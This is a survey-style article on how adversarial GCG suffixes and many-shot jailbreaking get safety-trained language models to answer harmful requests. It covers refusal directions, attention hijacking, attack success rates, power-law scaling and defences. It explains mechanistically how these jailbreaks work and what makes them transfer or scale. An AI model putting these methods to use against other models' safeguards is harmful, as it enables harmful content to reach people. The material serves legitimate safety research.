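# How context leads language models into unsafe answers: in-context conditioning compared with adversarial suffixes

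## How a prompt shapes a model's answer, and what safety training changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who turn such a model into an assistant give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse most requests for help with things like burglary or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to refuse. One well-studied kind adds an adversarial suffix to the request, a short string of mostly meaningless tokens found by automated search. Other jailbreaks put ordinary readable text before the request, such as hundreds of examples in which an assistant complies (many-shot jailbreaking), a long passage on an unrelated subject, or a conversation that moves gradually toward the forbidden subject. These work by in-context conditioning, the effect that text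 already in the prompt has on what the model writes next. In-context conditioning does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

Researchers disagree about why readable context can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Their explanations all depend on how a model turns a prompt into an answer and how safety training changes that process.

### From the prompt to the next token

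A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product in which each token depends on all the tokens to its left:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To answer a question, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token from them, adds it to the text and repeats. The user's words and the model's own earlier words enter this calculation in the same way, as preceding text. A chat assistant's software therefore wraps each message in chat-template tokens, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins.

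Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by representing the token at each position as a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to each vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

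Two kinds of component write into the residual stream. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position without looking at any other position. An attention head carries information between positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, set out the computation as follows. The head derives three smaller vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. For a given position i it compares the query there with the key at every position j, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

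aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream with a matrix W, and adds it at position i:

update at i = W × (sum over j of aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

In a model that writes text from left to right, j runs only over position i and the positions before it.

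Attention is the only way for earlier text to affect a later token, because the MLPs and the final conversion into scores work on one position at a time. A sentence at the top of a prompt can therefore change the answer only if some head gives it weight and copies something from it. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) rely on this fact in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* to trace how a suffix acts. The softmax makes each head's weights at a given position add up to one, so a head that gives more weight to one stretch of text has less left for the rest. Weight is an imperfect measure of influence, though, because a small weight on a large value vector can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Ferrando and colleagues therefore recommend measures that take the size of the vectors into account.

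Suppose a prompt reads "sparrow: blue; salmon: red; eagle: blue; trout: red; owl:". A capable model will most likely continue with "blue". It picks up the rule that birds are blue and fish are red from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights, and the rule does not carry over to a new conversation without those lines. This is in-context learning. Each pair in the list is a demonstration, or shot, and attention heads carry what the demonstrations have in common to the position where the model predicts the next token. In-context conditioning is a broader term that also covers the way a formal question draws a formal reply, and any way a prompt makes a model more likely to give an answer the developers did not want.

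### The refusal direction

A base model, which has only been pre-trained on a large body of text, has no particular habit of refusing. Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate human-written answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. In this stage the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights using a reward that reflects human preferences. How these adjustments change the model internally was largely unknown until 2024, when Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, they found that removing this direction suppresses refusal of harmful requests and adding it produces refusals of harmless ones.

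A direction here is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use the standard method to find the refusal direction. They run the model on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones, and record the residual stream at one fixed token position. For Gemma-2-9B, one of their models, that position is the chat-template token directly before the answer. They average each group of vectors, subtract the benign average from the other, and scale the difference to length one to get the refusal direction r. If x is the residual stream at some position, the product x · r measures how strongly the direction is present there. Replacing x with x + αr, where α is positive, strengthens refusal, while replacing it with x − (x · r)r removes the direction.

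Later work has kept the general approach but cast doubt on whether a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, so Arditi's direction would be one of infinitely many that control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities, and of questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Yet strengthening any one of the 11 had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together, and only the manner of refusal differed. *A Unified Mechanistic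 Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds, although the strength of the effect varied considerably between model families.

Removing a refusal direction had less uniform effects than strengthening it. When Joad's team removed the direction derived from safety prompts, refusals of safety prompts fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal in every category. Changing a single direction can evidently affect a mechanism with several parts, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only or complete form in which the model represents it.

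According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction, read at the end of the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, read at the template tokens that follow. They found that some jailbreaks weakened refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. Refusal routing is the path by which detecting a harmful request leads, or fails to lead, to a refusal. A low reading on the refusal direction is therefore good evidence that refusal has weakened, but poor evidence of where on that path the failure occurred.

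### Models that reason before they answer

The 2024 finding concerned chat models that answer at once. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, so a refusal can form at many more points. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers for each chain. For many prompts, whether the model refused depended heavily on the chain, and varied much less among answers that followed the same one.

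In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the larger model's output, the first sentence of the chain of thought often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers had trained it to reason about safety policies, the outcome emerged more gradually. Removing the refusal direction raised compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on benign reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

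In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured how the residual stream and the chain of thought each affect refusal in the 8-billion-parameter member of the same distilled family. Steering the residual stream overturned 39 per cent of refusals when they held the chain of thought fixed and 70 per cent when they deleted it. When the model wrote a new chain under steering, the figure was 94 per cent, and the new chain kept about half of that effect (48 per cent) after they switched the steering off. This looks like in-context conditioning by the model's own words, since the chain is part of the context for the answer. Both studies used small open models, so neither settles how far the pattern holds in the much larger systems that companies deploy.

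### Safety training and the first few words

In ordinary chat models, the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and Gemma-7B's chat version began with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent. They then tried these openings on base models that had received no safety training. Forcing the Llama base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent.

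A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal, because refusals in ordinary text continue that way. Safety training can therefore do well on its own tests just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely. To check whether this happens, Qi's team compared the safety-trained and base versions of each model token by token along harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more tokens.

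Qi and colleagues' explanation is that nothing in the usual training penalises the shortcut. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what the model generates, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever generates the bad beginnings it could learn to recover from. Fine-tuning attacks, which change the weights, exploit the same weakness. Six small updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and its answers changed most in the first few tokens.

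These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, and shallowness is a product of the training method, so newer methods can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. A model's internal state also still carries some sign of harm after a bad answer has begun. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the template tokens that normally open an answer into the middle of a harmful one. A simple classifier could detect the harmful content from the model's state at those tokens, while the signal at the ordinary words of the answer was much weaker. The model's assessment of a request seems to be easiest to read at the chat-template tokens, which receive all information from the request and the surrounding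 text through attention.

### How researchers measure and test

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually another model, counts as answered. Rates from different papers are not directly comparable because the judges and their thresholds for success differ. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each answer as harmful or not, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues used a classifier that grades answers from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.65 and above as successes.

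Negative log-likelihood is a finer measure because it shows a shift in the model's probabilities before any answer changes. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a text, which is a sum with one term for each token. A lower value means the text is more likely. A ten-token reply scores about 6.9 if the model assigns each token a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if it assigns each token 0.9.

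Neither number measures what happens inside the model, so researchers study that by intervening on its computations. Attention knockout blocks one path of information by setting the attention scores between two stretches of text to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the later stretch gives the earlier one no weight. If a jailbreak then fails, it needed that path. Patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. If an activation from a successful jailbreak makes a failed one succeed, that activation carried enough of the effect to matter.

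Both tests can give misleading results. Ferrando and colleagues point out that some interventions push a model into states it would never reach on real text, and that later components sometimes compensate for a disabled part (self-repair). Knockout also increases the weight on the remaining text, because the softmax redistributes the weight that the blocked text would have received.

A short optimised string and a long readable context can both lead a model to comply with an unsafe request. Both affect the reply only through attention, and if the model answers immediately, they must take effect by the first few tokens. Do they do the same thing inside the model?

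## How adversarial suffixes work

Researchers have traced how suffixes affect a model's internals in more detail than they have for long readable contexts. A suffix is short and usually sits between the request and the chat-template tokens, so an experimenter can swap one string for another without changing the rest of the prompt. Most of the detailed evidence comes from a single study of strings produced by one search method.

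### What the search optimises for

The method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. The search has a narrow target. It looks for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model as likely as possible to begin its answer by agreeing. In other words, it minimises the negative log-likelihood of an agreeing opening:

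loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

The loss does not include the rest of the answer. Zou's team expected a model that began by agreeing to go on and supply the harmful content. They did not target a complete harmful answer because a model can answer the same request in many ways and they wanted strings that worked on many requests. A target of a few words is probably enough because safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, so a string that changes the opening back removes most of the protection.

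The search chooses tokens only for their effect on the loss, so the string need not be grammatical. The search also uses the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Computing them requires access to the weights.

In 2023 a single string could work on many different requests, and strings found by searching on small open models also worked on commercial systems. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent on Claude. Developers have since replaced all of these systems, so the rates are of historical interest. To understand the mechanism, it is still useful to ask why a string tuned to a few requests works on others at all.

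### Blocking and restoring the suffix's path

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied this question mainly on Gemma2-2B-it, a Google chat model with about two billion parameters. They ran 300 searches and included strings from intermediate stages, which gave about 1,200 suffixes in total. They attached each suffix to each of 741 harmful instructions, producing nearly 900,000 prompts. They define a suffix's universality as the share of instructions on which it succeeds. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2 per cent of the instructions, and the strongest on 20 to 60 per cent, although each search had targeted only one harmful request.

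Many GCG suffixes also did more than elicit the agreeing opening that the search had optimised for. In a prefilling test, the researchers write that opening themselves and let the model continue. Prefilling succeeded more often with these suffixes than with a filler string of exclamation marks.

To trace how the suffix affects the answer, the team applied attention knockout to 1,000 successful attacks. They blocked attention to the suffix from one later stretch of text at a time, in every layer, and counted how many attacks then failed. Almost every attack failed when they blocked the path from the suffix to the chat-template tokens, the few tokens before the answer starts. Blocking other paths, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the answer, made attacks fail only occasionally. The suffix evidently works mainly through the template tokens, and the model's direct attention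 to it while writing the answer contributes little.

Blocking this path seems to do more than stop the model from opening with agreement. When Ben-Tov's team blocked it and forced the answer to begin with various other tokens, including blank spaces, random punctuation and the word "Sure", nearly all attacks still failed. They also repeated the knockout with a full agreeing opening prefilled. The path to the template tokens was again the most important, and for most suffixes blocking it defeated more than 60 per cent of the attacks. The suffix therefore seems both to produce the agreement and to make the model less likely to refuse after agreeing.

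Knockout shifts the blocked weight onto the rest of the prompt, including the harmful request, so some of the refusals may be a side effect of the test. Patching tests the same path without blocking anything. The team formed 300 pairs of prompts with the same harmful request, one from a successful attack and one from a failed attack. They ran each failed prompt and replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens with those from the successful prompt. In most pairs, this alone turned the failure into a success. Extending the patch into the answer helped slightly more, mostly within the first few tokens.

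The failed prompt kept its own ineffective suffix throughout, so the successful suffix does not need to be present once it has affected the template tokens. However, the patched activations contain everything that attention moved to those tokens from both the request and the suffix. The test therefore does not show whether the attack worked because the suffix added something or because less information from the request reached those tokens.

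### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured how much each part of the prompt contributes. Consider one layer and the last chat-template token, at position e. Each earlier token j adds something to the residual stream at e through the attention heads. Adding up over the heads h, and leaving aside the details of normalisation, its contribution is

cⱼ = sum over h of Wₕ × aₑⱼ vⱼ

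where the attention weight a and the value vector v belong to head h. Let u be the sum of these contributions over all tokens, which is the total update that attention makes at that position. The dominance score of a stretch of text T, such as the suffix, is then

D(T) = (sum over j in T of cⱼ) · u / (u · u)

The dot product measures how far the contribution from T points in the same direction as the total update. Dividing by u · u makes the scores of all the tokens add up to one, so each score is roughly a share of the update. For example, suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the suffix contributed (3, 1) and the request (1, −1). The total would be (4, 0), so the suffix would score 12/16 = 0.75 and the request 4/16 = 0.25. Text whose contribution pointed against the total would score below zero. A head can give a token a large attention weight but write very little from it, and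 the score accounts for this because it uses the vectors that heads write.

The team first compared two prompts with the same harmful request, one ending in a filler string and the other in a successful GCG suffix. With the GCG suffix, the request's share of the update began to fall after about the seventh layer and gradually vanished, while the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth layer onward. They call this effect hijacking.

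They then averaged the score over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful requests, each combined with six kinds of suffix: random characters or words, an irrelevant sentence, a formatting instruction, an insistent demand to start with something harmless, an insistent demand to start with agreement (a handwritten jailbreak), and GCG strings. The GCG strings contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, including the handwritten jailbreak. They also stood out when attached to benign requests. Successful GCG attacks combined a dominant suffix with a heavily suppressed request. The suffix's score varied widely among failed attacks, so a high score alone does not guarantee success.

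All six kinds of text come after the request and are roughly 20 tokens long. The team did not compute the score for a long passage or demonstrations placed before the request, so 1.5 does not measure how suffixes compare with that sort of context. There is some evidence that attention relates differently to success when the added text is readable. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that harmful wrappers, text that surrounds a request, consistently drew attention, but by the same amount whether the model complied or refused. That experiment compared attention weights, which the dominance score was designed to improve on, so the two results may not conflict.

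### Why some suffixes work on many requests

If hijacking causes the jailbreak, stronger hijackers should succeed on more requests. Ben-Tov's team tested this on 350 suffixes. They averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of harmful requests and compared it with the suffix's universality, meaning how many requests it succeeds on. The correlation was strongest in the later-middle layers, 18 to 21, and absent in the first and last layers. At layer 20 the rank correlation was 0.55, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 at layer 21 with 100 suffixes.

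A high score might be a by-product of success, so the team repeated the analysis using only prompts that the model had refused. The trend remained, and it also held when they measured the score on a single request chosen at random. Dominance thus appears to be a property of the suffix that is present before the model writes anything. Still, the correlation of 0.55 is moderate and accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the suffixes' ranks.

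Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, approached universality through the refusal direction. They produced 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four chat models, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and tried them on 100 harmful requests. For each request and suffix they calculated the suffix push:

push = x(request) · r − x(request + suffix) · r

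Here r is the refusal direction, and x is the residual stream at the last token of the instruction. A large push means the suffix moves the model's state far from refusal.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a regression to 990,000 pairs of requests and suffixes per model, excluding pairs in which the suffix was made for that request. The push predicted success in all four models. Increasing it by one standard deviation, with the other factors at their average, multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by more than 20 in the other three. In Vicuna, how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without a suffix mattered even more. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction had smaller effects, which differed in sign between models. The similarity in meaning between a request and the one the suffix was made for explained no more than about 5 per cent of the variation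 in success, so a universal suffix does not depend much on requests having related topics.

The push and the dominance score probably describe two stages of one process, in which the suffix takes over the update at the end of the prompt and so weakens the refusal signal. In support of this link, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a suffix suppressed the transfer of the refusal direction between token positions, and that the eight heads that wrote most of it shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. But Ball and colleagues did not measure dominance, and their regression shows association rather than cause. The factors they measured also explained only 19 per cent of the variation in success in Llama 3.2, compared with 50 to 69 per cent in the other models.

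### Weakening the suffix's influence

A defence based on the hijacking account provides a further causal test. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens by weight, and reduced the top 1 per cent to a tenth of their strength. The method does not depend on detecting a suffix, so they could apply it to every prompt, including benign ones.

They tested the defence on 1,500 GCG prompts for each of three models, chosen so that 60 per cent succeeded without it. With the defence in place, the success rate fell to 9.3 per cent on Gemma2-2B, 16.3 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The models remained almost as useful, with scores on a test of general knowledge and on a comparison of answers to ordinary instructions falling by at most 2.2 percentage points.

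The result supports the claim that much of the attack's effect depends on a few strong links. It is weaker evidence that the defence would keep working against new attacks, because the suffixes came from searches against the undefended models. A search against a defended model might find suffixes that spread their influence over more links.

The three models are also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none writes a chain of thought before answering. In a reasoning model, thousands of tokens may separate the template tokens from the final answer, so we cannot assume from this study that the same short path would decide the outcome. The researchers examined only GCG suffixes and leave open whether hijacking occurs with other kinds of attack. They measured how much the suffix adds through attention, but did not investigate what that contribution represents or what the MLPs do with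 it.

### How suffixes differ from readable context

The most obvious difference between adversarial suffixes and in-context conditioning is length. The GCG strings in Ben-Tov's collection are 20 tokens long. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful answers was still rising at that length. A suffix has to change the model's state with very little text, which may be why each token has so much influence. A long context can combine many small effects, and the next section describes how regularly the total effect grows with the number of demonstrations.

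The two methods also differ in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and is computed as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Alon and Kamfonas found that adversarial suffixes typically have high perplexity, which a detector can use to flag them (cited in Yin, Han and Li, 2026, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*). A list of fluent questions and answers would pass such a filter, so a detector has to judge its content instead. However, the example GCG string that Ben-Tov and colleagues print contains several recognisable words, some of them related to agreeing, so part of its effect could come from ordinary meaning.

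Suffix search needs gradients, and therefore the weights of at least one model, but demonstrations can be written without either. Anil and colleagues had a separate model write their demonstrations, and put them in the prompt without any search against the target model. They found that these demonstrations worked on models from several developers. Suffixes can also transfer to models whose weights the searcher does not have, as they did in 2023, but unreliably. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes with high success rates on three base models never worked on versions adapted with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. The paper proposes a defence, so this may overstate the effect of routine fine-tuning, but it suggests that a suffix can depend on fine details of the weights.

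Position is the hardest of the differences to interpret. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, studied GCG strings on five models with about 7 billion parameters each. Moving a string from one side of the request to the other could change whether it succeeded. They also measured how much attention the opening words of the answer gave to each part of the prompt. When the string followed the request, the later layers gave it more weight, in line with Ben-Tov's account. When the string came first, most layers gave more weight to the request, even though the attack had succeeded, and only the early layers gave more weight to the string.

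This limits how far the hijacking account applies, since an attack can succeed without drawing most of the attention at the end of the prompt. It does not refute the account, because Eddoubi's team measured attention weights rather than contributions, and did so from the answer rather than the template tokens. The result is relevant to readable context, which also typically comes before the request.

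Anil and colleagues also combined the two methods. They put a GCG suffix after every demonstration and after the final request, then measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer. The suffix made a harmful answer far more likely when there were no demonstrations, but made much less difference when there were many. They speculated that the suffix worked only at a particular position and lost its effect as each new demonstration shifted it, but they did not test this inside the model.

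Their follow-up experiment gives the guess only partial support. When they optimised a suffix on prompts that already contained demonstrations, and added it only after the final request, its effect did not depend strongly on the number of demonstrations. This suggests that a suffix can still work in a different position if it was optimised on prompts with demonstrations. However, the original suffix may have failed because of the surrounding text rather than its position. A third possibility is that the demonstrations had already made a harmful answer so likely that the suffix could add little. Measuring the dominance score at the template tokens while adding demonstrations one by one could help separate these explanations. If the suffix kept its share of the update but made less difference to the answer, the third explanation would look more likely than a loss of influence.

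## Many-shot jailbreaking and its scaling law

A suffix is a single fixed string, but a researcher can add demonstrations a few at a time and measure the model at each step. Anil and colleagues did this in a study published in April 2024 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier jailbreaks of this kind used only a handful of demonstrations, partly because models could not take in many more. At the start of 2023, a typical context window, the most text a model can process at once, held about 4,000 tokens. A year later, some models had windows of a million or more. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so its success rates don't describe current models. The pattern in those rates is still the main result that a theory of in-context conditioning has to explain.

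### From five demonstrations to 256

The team used the same final questions at every prompt length, so longer prompts differed from shorter ones only in having more demonstrations. They tested three kinds of task. The first consisted of malicious requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second used yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and the assistant in the demonstrations always gave the malevolent answer. The third used harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, and the assistant in the demonstrations replied with insults.

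The insult task is useful for testing theories because its final question contains nothing to refuse. A model's failure to notice a harmful request therefore does not explain the result.

Anil and colleagues report that the method never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. Their detailed results for malicious requests show this change as the percentage of final questions that drew a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier that matched human labels 98 per cent of the time.

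| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. "Consistently" overstates a rate of 39 per cent, and the number of demonstrations needed varied a great deal with the task. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations, and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256.

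The team also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, but only on the yes-or-no personality questions. About 128 demonstrations were enough for every model to adopt the malevolent answers, and the rate of such answers eventually approached 100 per cent. This is good evidence that the effect was not peculiar to Anthropic's training. It is weaker evidence of how readily the other four models would have written out dangerous instructions, since a one-word answer departs much less from their safety training.

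Part of the team repeated the test on HarmBench, a public benchmark, with separately written code and GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 produced the harmful behaviour in 31 per cent of 200 cases. The best automated method in HarmBench's original tests of the same model reached 2 per cent.

### The power law

The success rates for malicious requests were close to zero at short lengths, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law:

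negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the starting level, because with one demonstration the formula gives C + K. The exponent a sets how fast the value falls as n grows, and K is a floor that remains no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contains.

If K is 0 and a is 0.5, the negative log-likelihood reaches 1 when C / √n = 1, so n = C². For a single-token answer such as "yes", a negative log-likelihood of 1 means a probability of about 37 per cent. Reaching it takes 100 demonstrations if C is 10 and 400 if C is 20, so doubling C quadruples the number required.

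On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and with K at 0, the law is a straight line:

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − a × log n

The line has intercept log C and slope −a. Raising the intercept makes a harmful answer less likely at every prompt length, but enough extra demonstrations will cancel this effect. Lowering a has a much larger effect. If a falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while C stays at 10, the required number of demonstrations rises from 100 to 10,000, and if a is 0, no number is enough.

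With C at 10 and a at 0.5, raising the floor K from 0 to 0.5 increases the number of demonstrations needed from 100 to 400. If K is 1 or more, the value never falls to 1. When the study's measurements form a straight line on the logarithmic graph, K is close to 0 over the range tested. Ordinary safety training mainly raised the intercept, so the researchers doubted that more of it would solve the problem.

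The law also explains why the effect looks like a threshold when the underlying change is smooth. For the earlier one-token answer, with C at 10, a at 0.5 and K at 0, five demonstrations give a negative log-likelihood of 4.5, or a probability of about 1 per cent. At 256 demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood is 0.625 and the probability is about 54 per cent. Because the probability depends exponentially on the negative log-likelihood, which falls steadily, it stays near zero for a while and then climbs. A theory of many-shot jailbreaking therefore does not need a mechanism that switches on at some critical length.

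The scaling law is less closely tied to the success rate for longer answers. The team measured the likelihood of answers that another model had written in advance, but a model that complies will usually do so in its own words. Likelihood and success rate generally moved together in the 2024 study, but the law does not directly predict how often a model complies.

### How much the shape of the curve proves

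Taken literally, the formula fails at the left-hand edge, since n^(−a) becomes infinite when there are no demonstrations. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues proposed a bounded version that stays finite there:

negative log-likelihood = C × (1 + n/n₀)^(−a) + K

The extra parameter n₀ sets roughly how many demonstrations it takes for the power-law decline to begin. Including it improved the fit to some of the researchers' data at small n, though they acknowledged that the improvement might come simply from having an additional parameter. They reported no error bars because they thought it more valuable to show the same trend on many datasets than to measure it precisely on one.

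Other formulas fit this sort of curve about as well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a power law, a bounded power law, a logistic curve and a Bayesian law on small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. The Bayesian law is derived by assuming that the model updates its probabilities for which task it faces. All four fitted the whole curve with nearly the same error, between 0.027 and 0.028 of the average value. The team then fitted each formula to the first 5 per cent of the points and predicted the rest, with errors of 0.049 for the Bayesian law, 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

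A good fit to a power law is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because a very different formula can fit the same points. The choice of formula matters more for forecasting, because it affects predictions of a model's behavior at 2,000 demonstrations from tests with 100. The comparison used toy models and measured errors in probability rather than log-likelihood, so the ranking may not carry over to large chat models.

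### What changes the intercept and what changes the slope

Harmless tasks produce the same kind of curve as many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six question-answering datasets, covering subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answer again followed a power law in the number of examples. The base model had received no safety training, so the curve can appear without refusal behaviour.

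Many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning both follow power laws, which the researchers took as a sign that the attack relies on the mechanisms of in-context learning. If so, blocking the attack might also damage a model's ability to learn useful tasks from examples. The inference is reasonable, but different processes can produce power laws. The researchers showed that a simplified model of an attention head produces one, but they did not test whether Claude 2.0 works that way.

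The subject of the harmful demonstrations seemed to have little effect on the slope, which was similar across the four categories of malicious request even though they had little in common. The differences in the table above may therefore come more from how unlikely each kind of answer was at the start than from how quickly the model learned it.

Larger models did have steeper slopes when the team compared versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes on the insult task. Even a modest increase in slope shortens the prompt considerably. With C at 10, raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the number of demonstrations needed from 100 to about 46. Anil and colleagues suggested that larger models are easier to jailbreak this way because they are better at in-context learning generally.

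Results in their appendix complicate that explanation. Using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, they fitted a combined law for model size and number of demonstrations to two harmless datasets, one of questions that invite common misconceptions and one of school mathematics problems. The law has the same slope for every model size, and only the floor K varies with size. It fitted both datasets well but failed on the psychopathy questions. So larger models do not always learn faster from examples, and the steeper slopes on harmful behaviour may need a separate explanation.

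Changing the format of the conversation moved the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged. On the insult task, the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". If anything, these changes made insults more likely. The researchers tentatively suggested that this was because the altered prompts lay outside the range of text that safety training had covered.

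They also examined the residual stream to see how a model handles unfamiliar labels. From 1,000 ordinary conversations they computed a direction that separates the user's label from the assistant's, then replaced both labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the vectors at the new words gradually aligned with the correct roles, even when the conversation began with the assistant's turn, which initially reversed the roles. Models evidently identify the speaker from the pattern of a conversation, so a defence that only removes the official labels leaves that pattern in place.

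The effect of the demonstrations depended on their topic, but not in a simple way. When the final question was about deception, demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category had no effect, while a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as the standard mixture. In the other categories, removing the matching topic usually weakened the effect, but the rate of harmful answers still rose with the number of demonstrations. The model must therefore pick up something more general from varied examples than a habit of answering questions about one subject. Anyone who explains the effect as heads copying earlier text would have to identify what they copy when that text is on a different subject, and why a narrow set of examples does not supply it.

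### Tests on newer models

The closest replication, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), found the same power-law relationship with up to 48 demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study, and the insult data came from that study, so this is not a fully independent check.

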